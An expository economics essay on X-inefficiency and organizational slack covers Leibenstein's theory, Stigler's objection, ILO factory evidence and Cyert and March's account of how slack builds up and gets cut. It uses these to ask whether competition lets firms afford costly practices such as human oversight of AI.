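# Organizational slack and X-inefficiency: whether firms under competition can afford costly practices

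## What slack and X-inefficiency mean

X-inefficiency is the gap between a firm's actual cost and the lowest cost at which it could make the same output with the inputs and knowledge available to it. The economist Harvey Leibenstein introduced the concept in 1966. Organizational slack is the difference between the resources a firm has and the payments needed to keep its members (workers, managers, owners, suppliers) taking part. Richard Cyert, an economist, and James March, a political scientist, set out the theory of slack in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. Both ideas conflict with the textbook assumption that firms always produce as cheaply as they can. If real firms don't, they may also be able to afford costly practices that their rivals do without.

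Suppose two furniture makers sell the same office chair for $100. One makes it for $90. The other pays someone to inspect every chair before it ships, which raises its cost by 3 percent, to $92.70. At a price of $100, the inspecting firm earns $7.30 a chair while its rival earns $10. Its owners may complain, but nothing forces it to close. If new sellers push the price down to $92, the rival still makes $2 a chair, but the inspecting firm loses 70 cents. It can then end the inspections, make up the 70 cents elsewhere, persuade its owners to bear the loss for a while, or leave the business.

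The inspection is a costly practice, meaning one that raises a firm's costs above those of a rival that does not do it, before counting any benefit. Whether the inspection lasts depends on how strongly competition pushes down prices and on what else the firm could cut.

### The terms, with numbers

Unit cost is total cost divided by the number of units made. A firm that spends $90,000 to make 1,000 chairs has a unit cost of $90.

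Allocative inefficiency is the loss from making the wrong mix or amount of goods because prices are distorted, and it can arise even if each firm produces at least cost. If the only seller of chairs charges $120 for a chair that costs $90 to make, a buyer who would have paid $105 goes without, and $15 of value is lost. Leibenstein, in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), calculated how large such losses might be across an economy. Suppose monopolies make half of national output, charge 20 percent too much, and face customers who buy 1.5 percent less for each 1 percent increase in price. Sales in those industries are then 30 percent too low. The loss is half the price gap times the quantity gap times the share of the economy involved: ½ × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.5, or 1.5 percent of national income. Leibenstein considered even these assumed figures enormous. The estimates he knew of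 put monopoly prices only about 8 percent too high, and the same calculation then gives a loss of roughly a quarter of 1 percent.

X-inefficiency arises inside the firm. If the first furniture maker spends $90 on each chair but could make it for $72 with the machines, staff and know-how it already has, its X-inefficiency is $18 a chair. In the dictionary entry *X-Efficiency*, Leibenstein (2018) explained that he chose the letter X because no existing term, such as "motivational inefficiency", covered everything that might be going on. Researchers usually turn the gap into a score between 0 and 1. The furniture maker would score 72/90, or 0.8, which means one-fifth of its spending is unnecessary. The average across many industries and countries is also about 0.8, according to Frantz (2018) in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*. Most of the studies he reviews are of banks,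 though, and their scores vary widely, from around 0.4 for China's state-owned banks in one study to 0.93 for Spanish banks in another.

Waste of this kind adds up quickly because it falls on every unit a firm makes, whereas a monopoly price causes a loss only on the units that go unsold. If costs in half the economy are 3 percent too high, the waste is 1.5 percent of output, as much as the loss from the enormous monopolies Leibenstein considered. He thought the true figure was often far higher, based largely on evidence from factories.

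Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. A firm that makes 110 chairs from the same labor, machines and materials with which another makes 100 has a TFP 10 percent higher. Since hours and planks don't add up directly, economists weight them. In the common form that Syverson (2010) gives in *What Determines Productivity?*, TFP is

output ÷ (capital^a × labor^b × materials^c),

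where each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input. If doubling all inputs doubles output, and the firm has chosen the cheapest mix of them, each exponent equals the input's share of total cost. (It is a little awkward to assume a cost-minimizing mix when the subject is firms that waste money, but that is one of the standard methods.) Say labor makes up 30 percent of a firm's cost and the firm takes on 10 percent more staff to check the work of the others. Its combined inputs rise by about 3 percent, and if output stays the same its TFP falls by about 3 percent.

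The fall in TFP doesn't necessarily mean that the checking is wasteful. TFP is the part of output that measured inputs don't explain. An inspector's hours count as an input, but the benefit of keeping a faulty chair from a customer may not be counted at all, so a careful firm can have the same low TFP as a badly run one.

Productivity dispersion is the spread of productivity among producers in one industry. If the plant at the 75th percentile makes 130 chairs from inputs that yield 100 at the 25th, the ratio is 1.3. Within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, Syverson found that the plant at the 90th percentile made on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs, and he cites ratios above 5 for China and India. A plant typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its lead or lag into the next year. Yet more productive firms are more likely to survive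 in nearly every country and period that economists have studied. Competition therefore drives out high-cost producers, but slowly enough that many are in business at any given time.

### Where slack and X-inefficiency part ways

Slack, in Cyert and March's sense, is something that a person receives or that the firm holds in reserve. X-inefficiency is the gap between a firm's actual costs and the lowest it could achieve, and it may benefit nobody. Some authors nearly treat the two as the same. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, a paper on how firms share out investment money, defines slack as the resources allocated beyond the minimum needed for the task, which is close to X-inefficiency.

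The furniture maker without the inspector has both slack and X-inefficiency. Of its $18 of excess cost, $13 comes from spoiled timber and badly scheduled machines, which benefits nobody. The other $5 pays for an easy working pace and some assistants the managers like having around, though staff and managers would stay without them. The firm also earns $10 a chair in profit, and its owners would keep their money in the firm for $6.

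| Per chair | Amount | X-inefficiency | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled timber, badly scheduled machines | $13 | $13 | none |
| Easy pace, spare assistants | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Profit beyond what the owners require | $4 | none | $4 |
| Total | $22 | $18 | $9 |

Management researchers call the two kinds of slack in the table absorbed and unabsorbed, and only absorbed slack overlaps with X-inefficiency. In *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, Suzuki (2013) describes absorbed slack as surplus stock, spare machine capacity or support staff already built into a firm's costs, and unabsorbed slack as cash and securities that managers can put to any use.

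A firm can spend the $9 of slack on a costly practice today if someone agrees to give it up. The $13 of spoiled timber and lost machine time becomes available only after someone notices the problem, works out a remedy and makes it last. An estimate that firms waste 20 percent of their costs therefore doesn't measure what they could spend on something else. It is better evidence for the weaker claim that firms have survived in markets with costs well above the minimum.

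### How competition removes a costly practice

Under competitive pressure, a firm may drop a costly practice, or it may keep the practice and lose ground to rivals that never had it. Economists make the same distinction when they ask why firms in competitive markets tend to be more productive. Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated With Competition?*, calls the two explanations the treatment effect and the selection effect. Under the treatment effect, a firm becomes more productive when it faces more competition and nothing else changes. Under the selection effect, less productive firms shrink or close, which raises the average productivity of those that remain even if no firm improves.

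An industry's average cost can fall because firms cut their costs or because high-cost firms close, and the average alone may not show which happened. Suppose three plants of equal size have unit costs of $80, $90 and $100, an average of $90. The average falls to $85 if competition makes each plant cut its unit cost by $5, but also if the $100 plant closes and the other two carry on as before.

Treatment and selection can end a costly practice at different points. Under treatment, managers may end the inspections as soon as they feel the pressure, perhaps long before the firm is in any danger, and the firm survives. Under selection, the inspections can continue until the firm can no longer bear the losses and closes. Owners who care strongly about the practice can resist treatment by refusing to order the inspections stopped, but under selection their refusal only delays the end.

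In Leibenstein's model, each firm sets its costs in response to the industry's average cost in the previous period. When the average falls, some firms cut their costs, which lowers the average again, and some marginal firms have to leave. This process can stop before costs reach the lowest possible level. In a simplified version, let the new average always be $40 plus half of the old one. An industry that starts at $100 goes to $90, then $85, then $82.50, and settles at $80, even if every firm in it could produce for $72. A costly practice could account for some or all of that $8 difference indefinitely. But each firm that drops the practice lowers the average, which can prompt other firms to cut their costs too.

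Many economists doubted Leibenstein's article because a monopolist keeps whatever it saves, and so should have reason to cut waste even without competition. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, identifies George Stigler, a defender of classical price theory, as the leading critic. According to Backus, Stigler objected that Leibenstein was using "motivation" in place of economic reasoning. Later theorists partly explained why competition could reduce waste. Owners can judge a manager better when they can compare the firm with rivals, and a manager who fears bankruptcy has a reason to work harder that a comfortable monopolist's manager lacks. If firms do always minimize costs, the apparent waste is mostly mismeasurement, and firms have less slack to draw on than the productivity figures suggest.

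### How a costly practice survives

The simplest way for a costly practice to survive competition is to pay for itself. If the inspector costs $2.70 a chair and prevents $3 of returns and repairs, the inspecting firm is 30 cents a chair better off than its rival, and competition favors it. Such practices don't always spread without help, as Leibenstein's example of working hours shows. Experiments during and after the First World War found that cutting the day from ten hours to eight often raised total output. Many firms would have gained by shortening hours before the rest of their industry, but most neither looked into it nor did it. Union pressure and national laws brought about the shorter day.

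A practice can also survive because every rival has to adopt it. If a law requires every chair to be inspected, the other firm's cost also rises to $92.70, the price in the tight market can rise from $92 to about $94.70, and both firms earn $2 a chair. Unions have imposed common costs in this way, and large customers or insurers can do the same. The requirement protects firms only from rivals that follow it, so a foreign maker that skips the inspection, or a domestic one that cheats, can still undercut those that comply.

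The slack argument applies only to the remaining case, in which the inspections don't earn back their cost, rivals don't bear that cost, and the firm pays for them out of slack. Cyert and March expected firms to do this. In a passage that Suzuki quotes, they wrote that slack funds innovations "that would not be approved in the face of scarcity" but that have strong backing from some part of the organization. Someone inside the firm has to want the inspections, and someone has to take less, whether owners who accept a lower profit or managers who lose an assistant. Suzuki contrasts this with the view of agency theorists, who study conflicts between managers and shareholders and see slack largely as waste that managers enjoy at the owners' expense. If they are right, a practice that depends on slack has to withstand pressure from the firm's own shareholders as well as its competitors.

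A firm can also lose its slack while its waste remains. Suppose the inspecting firm is like its rival in every other respect, so it has $9 a chair to spare before it pays the inspector. When the price falls from $100 to $92, only $1 of that is left, which does not cover an inspector who costs $2.70. The firm still wastes $13 in spoiled timber and lost machine time. If it recovered $1.70 of that, it could keep the inspections going, at least until its rival reduced the same waste and cut its price.

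Real practices often recover part of their cost and draw on slack for the rest. An inspector who costs $2.70 and saves $2, for example, needs only 70 cents from slack.

### Why ask this about human oversight of AI

Human oversight of an AI system means people checking, approving, correcting or stopping what the system does. Oversight takes time and wages, which a rival can save by letting the same system run unchecked, so some expect competition to remove it. A possible answer, the slack argument, is that firms have survived for years with far larger unnecessary costs, so they might survive this one too. Assessing that argument means separating it from the other two explanations, because oversight that catches expensive errors, or that the law requires of everyone, could last even in a market with no slack.

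Most of the evidence comes from industries that had nothing to do with AI. Factories that advisers from the International Labour Organization (ILO) visited suggest how large X-inefficiency can be, and the firms that Cyert and March studied illustrate how slack builds up and who gets to spend it. An experiment in Indian weaving mills offers evidence on why managers leave profitable improvements unused. American concrete plants help to separate treatment from selection, and the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes are a case of costly work rules coming under foreign competition. Banks and firms with legal protection against takeovers show what managers spend money on when they are under less pressure. Nuclear power stations that passed to competitive owners are closer to the question, because the practice at risk there was safety. Software companies and other firms where people already review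 AI output supply the missing figures on what the review costs and how much of that cost it earns back.

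## Factories visited by ILO advisers: the evidence for X-inefficiency

In his 1966 article, Leibenstein compared two sets of estimates. The first came from economists who had calculated how much a country loses because monopolies and tariffs distort its prices. Arnold Harberger put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 percent of national product in 1929, and David Schwartzman put it at 0.01 percent in 1954. Other estimates put the loss from tariffs at 0.18 percent in Germany and at most 1 percent in Britain. Harberger also estimated a loss of 9 to 15 percent for Chile, but he used deliberately extreme assumptions and no actual data, and Leibenstein expected a careful study to find 1 or 2 percent.

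The second set of evidence came from factories that had taken outside advice. After the advisers visited, these factories often needed over a quarter less labor per unit, without any new capital.

Leibenstein could have made his point with far smaller savings. If monopolies run a third of all industries and their costs are only 0.3 percent too high, the waste is 0.1 percent of output, which exceeds Harberger's estimate of the loss from monopoly prices. It is hard to believe that the managers of a comfortable firm couldn't cut costs by 0.3 percent if they had to.

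### What the advisers changed

The ILO, now a United Nations agency, mostly set labor standards for industrial countries until the late 1940s. Williams (2020) describes in *The Will to Develop Isn't Enough* how it then turned to economic development. Governments such as India's and Indonesia's wanted rapid growth but were short of capital, and better management could increase output from the machines they already had.

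The missions were small. *Oral Answers to Questions* (1953), from the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, records that five British experts had been in India since December 1952 and that the Indian government had spent 21,835 rupees on them in that financial year. The ILO's *Report to the Government of Burma on a productivity demonstration mission* (1958) covers a four-month visit.

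Mostly the advisers made simple changes. They moved machines so that work flowed better between them, changed how people handled materials, cut waste, trained workers and supervisors, and in some places tied pay to output. Leibenstein took his figures from a longer compilation by the economist Peter Kilby. These are some of them:

| Operation | Rise in productivity | Labor saved per unit | Capital saved per unit |
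|---|---|---|---|
| India, one operation in engineering firms | 500% | 83% | 83% |
| India, all operations in engineering firms | 102% | 50% | 50% |
| Burma, molding railroad brake shoes | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Israel, refrigerator assembly | 75% | 43% | 43% |
| Israel, diamond cutting and polishing | 45% | 31% | not given |
| Indonesia, radio assembly | 40% | 29% | 29% |
| Malaya, furniture | 10% | 9% | 9% |
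| Thailand, cigarettes | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The savings follow from the productivity figures. If a worker makes twice as much in a day, each unit takes half the labor, so a rise of 100 percent is a saving of 50 percent. In general a rise of g saves g/(1 + g), and for the Israeli refrigerators that is 0.75/1.75, or 43 percent. Kilby's figures put the labor saving above 25 percent in 16 of the 26 operations for which Leibenstein reproduced a single number. (One of them, a weaving operation in Pakistan, combines a productivity rise of 141 percent with a saving of 29 percent, which can't both be right. A rise of 41 percent would fit, so the 1 in front is probably a misprint.)

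Leibenstein called these savings reductions in unit cost, which makes them sound larger than they are, because they cover labor and capital but not materials. If metal and fuel make up 60 percent of the cost of a brake shoe, halving the labor and capital in it cuts its total cost by 20 percent. Some of the largest figures also come from a single operation. The Indian engineering firms raised productivity sixfold in one operation but only doubled it across all operations, which is still a very large gain from rearranging a workshop.

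Leibenstein wrote of these factories that "representativeness has not been established," though he saw no sign in the mission reports that the advisers had looked for easy cases. But there are reasons to suspect some selection. A factory had to let the advisers in, and a team sent to give a demonstration has reason to start where an improvement will show. The ILO was also promoting its approach. Williams describes an organization that advertised simple solutions based on Western management, and finds mixed results in the 1950s, with considerably more success in India than in Indonesia, where the government changed almost every year.

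Leibenstein's contrast could hold even if the factories were unrepresentative. If only a twentieth of the economy could cut its costs by 20 percent and the rest could save nothing, the waste would still be 1 percent of output, about 14 times Harberger's figure for monopoly. But an ordinary firm would then have no costs to spare, and the slack argument depends on the typical firm having some.

In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short note on his own article, Leibenstein later wrote that X-inefficiency can cost up to 30 times as much as the misallocation of resources. If misallocation costs 0.07 percent of national product, X-inefficiency would cost up to about 2 percent. This is a fairly modest estimate, since the ratio would have been over 350 if every firm had been able to save 25 percent.

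J. Johnston studied management consultants in a rich country, Britain, and found about 600 consulting jobs whose results he could measure. Productivity rose by 53 percent on average, by 30 percent at the lower quartile and by 70 percent at the upper one, and clients earned a return of about 200 percent on the fees. Leibenstein thought the study was very careful. But its firms had chosen to hire a consultant, many of them presumably because they knew something was wrong. Many of the jobs may also have covered only part of a plant, since one would expect a return of more than 200 percent on the fee if productivity in an entire company had risen by half.

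Leibenstein argued that few firms bought such profitable advice because managers don't look for help while things are going reasonably well. Three textile mills in Pakistan saved about 20 times what the whole ILO mission cost that year. Yet when ILO staff returned to demonstration projects in India and Pakistan after a year or more, they found that some managers had gone back to their old methods. According to the mission reports, managers who had seen a technique succeed in one part of a plant also didn't try it in the others, although they easily could have. These managers knew the techniques, so a lack of information can't fully explain their costs.

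### Why the same inputs give different outputs

A textbook firm buys labor, machines and materials and knows what output it will get. Leibenstein gave four reasons why a real one doesn't.

Labor contracts are incomplete because an employer can specify hours and pay, but how hard and how carefully someone works depends largely on custom, supervision and the worker's own judgment. At a textile mill in Lyallpur, Pakistan, better labor relations raised productivity by 30 percent. The only other change was that a fifth fewer workers quit.

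Managers also don't fully know their production function, the relation between a factory's inputs and its output. They know roughly what the present arrangement yields, but they can only find out what another would yield by trying it. At a steel plant in Horndal, Sweden, output per hour of work rose by 2 percent a year although the owners made no new investment and kept maintenance to a minimum, presumably because the people there kept finding better ways to run it.

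Some inputs, mainly good management, are not for sale, or not on the same terms to everyone. In poor countries, credit may depend on family connections. Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years one had nearly twice the labor productivity of the other. The less productive refinery began to improve quickly only when a completely new management took over the same workforce.

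Finally, competing firms are uncertain what their rivals will do, so they tacitly cooperate in some respects and copy one another's techniques. Leibenstein left this reason out when he listed the causes again at the end of his article, but it bears most directly on whether competition removes waste. A lazy shift or a badly laid out workshop explains why one firm's costs are high, but not why its rivals fail to take its customers. If the rivals take their standards from each other, they may all be inefficient in the same way.

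### A model in which costs settle above the minimum

Leibenstein built a model on the idea that firms take their standards from each other. The earlier example of an industry whose costs stop falling at $80 comes from this model. Its managers react to what other firms are doing instead of searching for the lowest possible cost. A company president whom Leibenstein quotes behaved a little like this. After his firm's spending missed the forecast by 30 percent, it tried new production methods and called in engineering consultants, both of which it could have done anyway.

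For each firm, Leibenstein drew a curve showing its unit cost in one period for each possible level of the industry's average cost in the period before. The curves slope upward because managers feel more pressure when their rivals' costs fall. They flatten at low costs because a firm that has made the easy savings has trouble finding more. Averaging the curves, weighted by each firm's share of output, gives a curve for the industry. The industry's average cost stops changing at the point on this curve where it equals the previous period's average.

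Leibenstein's lines are curves, but a straight one is easier to calculate with. As a linear illustration, take the rule from the earlier example again, with the lowest possible unit cost now at $70:

cost this period = 40 + 0.5 × last period's industry average.

An industry that starts at $100 halves its distance from $80 in each period, as before. At $80 the rule gives $40 + $40 = $80, so no firm has a reason to change. (This point is the solution to A = 40 + 0.5A, where A is the average.) Each firm then wastes $10 a unit, and none puts pressure on the others.

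Costs can also rise to this level. If the industry started at the minimum of $70, its costs would rise to $75, then $77.50, and on toward $80. If advisers brought one small factory down to $70 while its competitors stayed at $80, the factory would be back at $80 one period later. This is a crude picture of what happened in India and Pakistan, but the advisers there did change the methods of a few factories without changing the pressure on the people who ran them.

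Suppose instead that the advisers taught every firm in the industry a way to save $3 a unit, so that the 40 in the rule becomes 37. Costs would then settle at $74. Each firm would save $3 directly and another $3 as the firms responded to each other's lower costs. Leibenstein used shifts of this kind to argue that the spread of existing knowledge could account for a good part of economic growth.

Some firms may really minimize their costs. Leibenstein allowed for them, and in his diagram their lines are flat. Let firms fixed at $70 take over half of the output in an industry that had settled at $80. The average drops to $75 at once. The other firms respond by cutting their costs to $77.50, which lowers the average to $73.75, and so on. The resting point solves

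A = 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × (40 + 0.5A) = 55 + 0.25A,

which gives an average of about $73.33 and a cost of about $76.67 for the firms that only react.

| Share of output from firms fixed at $70 | Industry average | Cost of the other firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80.00 | $80.00 |
| Half | $73.33 | $76.67 |
| Nine-tenths | $70.53 | $75.26 |

The example of efficient rivals leads other firms to cut costs, but even when those rivals make nine-tenths of the output, the remaining firms stop cutting at about $75 a unit. Only a lower price can make them cut further or drive them out. If efficient firms make half of the output and the price is $78, they earn $8 a unit and the others earn $1.33, so all of them can stay in business. If the efficient firms then expand, or more like them enter, until the price falls to $75, a firm with costs of $76.67 loses money on every sale. In Leibenstein's model, marginal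 firms leave when the price is too low, so high-cost firms last only as long as efficient ones are scarce or can't grow.

A costly practice could survive in such an industry, because the rule fixes a firm's total cost regardless of what the money buys. The firm at $76.67 spends $6.67 more than it needs to. If it spent $2.70 of that on inspecting its products and wasted the other $3.97, its position against its rivals would be the same as if it had wasted all $6.67.

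The model shows only that costs might settle above the minimum. If the rule used 35 instead of 40, the industry would settle at exactly $70, with no waste. Leibenstein drew his lines so that they stayed above the minimum, and he had no estimates of their height or slope. The factory reports make his assumption plausible for some firms in some countries, but they don't show how a firm's costs respond when its rivals' costs fall.

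### Whether competition finishes the job

Leibenstein argued in 1966 that X-inefficiency depends partly on competitive pressure, and that people choose less comfort at work when competition makes it expensive. He also cited American experience that firms look for savings when they are in trouble. The iron ore mines around the Great Lakes also did this when foreign ore threatened them. One could conclude that enough competition would eliminate the waste.

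Leibenstein's later paper, *Aspects of the X-Efficiency Theory of the Firm* (1975), models the firm as a collection of people who each decide how much effort to make. No "supermanager" sets price, technique and quantity together at the cheapest combination. Everyone has some discretion over what the job involves and settles on a compromise between what they would like to do and what they think they ought to do. They also have what Leibenstein called inert areas, ranges within which they go on as before even though a change would bring some gain. In this model firms do not minimize costs, and this may hold even under competition.

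The reasoning is that competition threatens the firm, but individuals decide how hard to work. A falling price worries the owner, but by the time that pressure has passed through the manager and the supervisor to the person at the machine, it may be too weak to change anyone's habits. That seems right as a description of many workplaces, but it is a result about what can happen in a model. Like the 1966 version, it doesn't account for a competitor whose staff happen to work harder, or whose owner supervises them directly, and who can therefore charge less and take the slack firm's customers.

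Leibenstein had two answers to this, which the Marginal Revolution blog post *X-inefficiency is an underrated idea* (2021) repeats. There may not be enough entrepreneurs of the right kind to start the better firm. And existing firms may put their energy into sheltering their profits from rivals, for instance by lobbying for a tariff, instead of cutting costs. Both answers are believable, and both imply that how much waste survives depends on local conditions, so an industry with many capable entrants and no protection would have little of it.

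### Stigler's objection

In his 1976 attack on X-inefficiency, Stigler accepted that most people could produce more if they tried harder, but he denied that this makes them inefficient, because they are getting something they like better. In his view, a worker who takes the day slowly is consuming leisure, which is also an output, even though factories don't record it. An owner who tolerates the slow pace has chosen one way of running a factory over another, and stricter supervision would have had drawbacks of its own. If one of two apparently identical plants does better because it has a better manager, the plants differed in an input that nobody measured.

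That leaves only ignorance and mistakes. Collecting information costs money, so a firm may sensibly stay ignorant of some things. As for mistakes, Stigler wrote that waste "is error within the framework of modern economic analysis", and he thought waste would not be a useful concept until economists had a theory of error.

A story that Leibenstein himself told supports the point about leisure. Leibenstein (1980), in *Microeconomics and the X-Efficiency Theory*, quotes Eleanor Dulles, later an American diplomat, on a New York hairnet factory where she had worked around 1920. The owner never visited it. Dulles devised a scheme under which workers who made 50 percent more hairnets could earn 30 to 40 percent more, and output went up. By the method used for the ILO figures, a 50 percent rise in productivity is a labor saving of 33 percent. But the workers wanted to be paid for the extra effort.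 With wages up 30 to 40 percent and output up 50 percent, the labor cost of a hairnet fell by only 7 to 13 percent, so most of the apparent waste had been an easier day for the workers.

Dulles's story answers most of Stigler's objection, but not all of it. The workers took the deal and, as Dulles remembered it, got very interested in their work, while the factory paid less for each hairnet. If both sides came out ahead, the easy pace had been worth less to the workers than it cost the firm, so it was inefficient even if it counts as leisure. Stigler could still attribute the old arrangement to ignorance, on the grounds that nobody had thought of the scheme before. The story is also a single recollection, some sixty years old by the time Leibenstein used it.

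Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the factories that went back to their old methods after the ILO advisers left, because their managers had seen the new methods work. Stigler would probably have looked for a hidden drawback. Perhaps the new methods needed constant supervision or caused quarrels with the workers, and after a year the managers decided the savings weren't worth the trouble. The mission results that Leibenstein reports don't rule this out. If so, the advisers overstated the savings by counting only the labor.

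The Egyptian refineries are the hardest case to judge. A new management improved the worse plant with the same workers, and Stigler could call the new managers a better input. That may be true, but the owners had kept the old ones for years while a refinery half a mile away was twice as productive. One could reply that the owners were poor judges of managers, and that judgment is also an input. At some point the explanation no longer rules anything out, because any gap between two firms can be attributed to a missing input.

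Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, replied that X-inefficiency results from incomplete contracts, discretion over effort and behavior that doesn't maximize anything, not from a lack of information or from errors. This answers Stigler's charge of ignorance directly, and the best support for it is the managers who abandoned methods they had already used successfully. It is also narrower than his position in 1966, when he listed imperfect knowledge of the production function among four causes and complained that firms don't search for information as well as they could. Without information as a cause, his explanation depends mostly on people failing to do what is best by their own standards. This is very hard to observe, since someone who keeps an old routine because change is a nuisance looks exactly like someone who has considered the matter and prefers the routine.

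Stigler and Leibenstein each established something, but less than he claimed. Stigler showed that a gap in measured output doesn't prove waste, since people give up some output for other things they value. But he assumed that firms minimize their costs without showing it, and relabeled whatever didn't fit. Leibenstein showed that buying the same inputs doesn't guarantee the same output, and that firms can know of a cheaper method and not use it. He didn't show how common this is, or that the method was still cheaper once managers had counted their own time and trouble.

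Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, concludes that Leibenstein and Stigler were largely talking at cross purposes about definitions. Perelman thinks that Leibenstein's reply was well reasoned but that Stigler's "combination of brilliance and bluster" mostly won over the profession. Mefford (2017) points out that managers have said little about X-efficiency, although reducing inefficiency is mainly their job.

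Leibenstein never published an empirical study, but Frantz (2012), in *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz*, counted 37 studies consistent with the theory up to 1986, another 55 by 1996 and over 100 more by 2011. Frantz concedes that an economist with firm neoclassical convictions can explain them all away. Counting consistent studies was unlikely to settle the argument, because Stigler's theory is consistent with most of the same results. A better test is to give advice to some firms and not to others and compare their profits, as economists later did in an experiment with Indian weaving mills.

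Whether Leibenstein or Stigler was right matters less for a costly practice than one might expect. Suppose a furniture maker's staff enjoy an easy working pace that adds $5 to the cost of each chair. If Stigler was right, the $5 is not wasted, because the staff value the easy pace. The chairs still cost $5 more than those of a rival with a brisker workforce on the same wages, and if the firm stays in business, the market has tolerated that difference. The dispute does affect who loses when the firm decides to spend the $5 on an inspector instead. On Leibenstein's account, part of the money may come from habits that nobody would miss, while on Stigler's it all comes from people who valued what they had and can be expected to ask for higher wages or leave.

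## Firms studied by Cyert and March: how slack builds up and is spent

While Leibenstein and Stigler argued over whether a firm's excess costs are waste, Cyert and March asked who receives the money. In their theory, a firm is a coalition of members who want different things from it. According to Sigerstad (2004), in *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?*, they took the idea partly from Chester Barnard, who had argued in 1938 that an organization must offer its members enough to keep them contributing.

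A firm with money to spare pays some members more than is needed to keep them, because nobody knows exactly how little each would accept. Cyert and March counted several such payments as slack, including high wages, perquisites for executives, low prices for customers, generous dividends and departments that grow without bringing in revenue. They thought virtually everyone in a firm gets such a payment at some time.

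### How slack grows and disappears

Slack builds up because aspirations, the results people have come to regard as acceptable, change slowly. When business improves, revenue rises faster than the members' demands, and the difference is slack.

Suppose a firm takes in $100 million and its members would stay for a total of $90 million, leaving $10 million of slack. Each year, as they get used to part of what they receive, they raise their demands by half of the previous year's slack. Revenue grows for three years, stalls for one and then falls.

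| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Needed to keep members | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 110 | 95.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 120 | 102.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 130 | 111.3 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 130 | 120.6 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 120 | 125.3 | −5.3 |

In year 5 the firm earns as much as it ever has, but its slack halves because people's demands are catching up with its revenue. In year 6 it can't satisfy everyone, even though its revenue is $20 million higher than at the start. How long the slack lasts depends on how fast people raise their demands. If they raised them by only a tenth of the slack each year, the firm would still have about $18 million of slack in year 6.

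Cyert and March thought that slack itself slows the adjustment. Money spent on extra assistants doesn't appear in reported profit, so shareholders don't learn to expect it. In a bad year, the firm can let the assistants go and report roughly the profit shareholders are used to.

A costly practice can become necessary through the same process. A furniture maker might start inspecting its chairs because it has money to spare, and after some years its customers might refuse to buy uninspected chairs. The inspector's wage would then no longer be slack, but part of what the firm needs to keep its members. Sigerstad makes the general point that a payment above the minimum in one year may be the minimum a few years later.

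### What a firm cuts first

In Cyert and March's theory, managers start looking for savings only when results fall below a target, and they begin close to the problem. If sales are too low, the sales department looks for a remedy, starting with something similar to what it already does. In the department store that Cyert and March studied, the buyer set most prices by fixed markup rules and looked for something better mainly when sales disappointed.

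If this doesn't solve the problem, the members bargain again over who gets what. Suzuki (2015), in *Organizational slack, search antecedents, and R&D*, quotes Cyert and March's view that the vulnerable activities are those, such as research, whose connection with the firm's major goals "is difficult to calculate concretely". They didn't expect the largest cuts to fall on whatever had grown most in the good years.

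Inspection has the same weakness, because the accounts record its cost but omit much of its benefit. A firm in trouble might therefore dismiss the inspector and keep an older, larger expense that somebody powerful can defend.

Uncertainty about results can protect an activity while money is plentiful. Suzuki argues that much corporate research continues as a kind of vested right. The engineers and laboratories are already there, the results may be years away, and nobody can show that the work has failed. Firms find it hard to keep funding this research once slack runs out.

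### Managers and their staff

Cyert and March saw no significant evidence that firms deliberately plan their slack. Oliver Williamson, an economist who wrote chapter 9 of their book, gave managers a larger role. In his model, managers want salary, security, status, power and professional distinction, and use the firm's slack to get them. They hire more staff than profit alone would justify, take perquisites, and keep some profit to invest as they like. The book's second edition, published in 1992, left the chapter out.

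In his 1970 book on corporate control, Williamson added that managers please themselves in prosperity and maximize profit in adversity, as Hiraike (平池, 1977) explains in *組織目的と組織統制* (Organizational Goals and Organizational Control). He thought that a company tends to run either tightly or with a good deal of slack, and rarely stays in between for long. If so, a practice that depends on slack is likely to end abruptly.

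Williamson also came to think that slack depends on how a company is organized. In a company organized by function, with departments such as production and sales, the department heads take part in top decisions and defend their own staff there. In a company with separate divisions, a head office can audit each division and move money to the most profitable ones. He expected such companies to come close to maximizing profit even in prosperity. Hiraike points out that this confines Williamson's earlier theory largely to the older type of company, organized by function.

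Caves and Krepps (1993), in *Fat*, looked for slack of this kind among the office staff of American manufacturers. In the median of 53 industries, the number of executives, administrators and managers grew by 20.6 percentage points more than output in the 1970s, while the number of professional and technical staff grew by 10.5 points less. The 1980s were harder for managers. The share of machine operators and laborers who lost long-held jobs fell from 16.9 percent in 1979–83, which included a recession, to 11.3 percent in the prosperous years 1985–89, but the share of managers who did so was 5.9 percent in both periods.

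Job losses alone don't show that the jobs had been unnecessary. A firm that sells less needs fewer people, and computers may have replaced some office staff. Caves and Krepps therefore compared changes in office employment across industries over four periods between 1967 and 1986, allowing for changes in output and relative pay. They tested whether industries cut more office staff when imports took a larger share of the market or when more of their firms changed owners. By the 1980s, both import competition and changes of ownership had significantly reduced office employment. Between 1987 and 1991, shareholders came to react favorably when companies announced reorganizations with white-collar layoffs.

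Both results fit the theory that firms had spare staff and cut them under pressure. Caves and Krepps claim no more than this, because a firm with no spare staff might also find it efficient to run a smaller office once foreign competitors arrive. Shareholders' favorable reaction makes waste more plausible, but shareholders can be wrong about which staff a company needs.

Caves and Krepps also explain why slack might build up in offices. A manager can count the chairs a carpenter makes, but office workers often produce something together, and counting their memos wouldn't show what the memos were worth. One survey of the literature concluded that there was no broadly acceptable way to measure white-collar productivity. Departments can also make work for each other. If one asks for a new kind of report, another needs more people to supply the figures, and both look busy.

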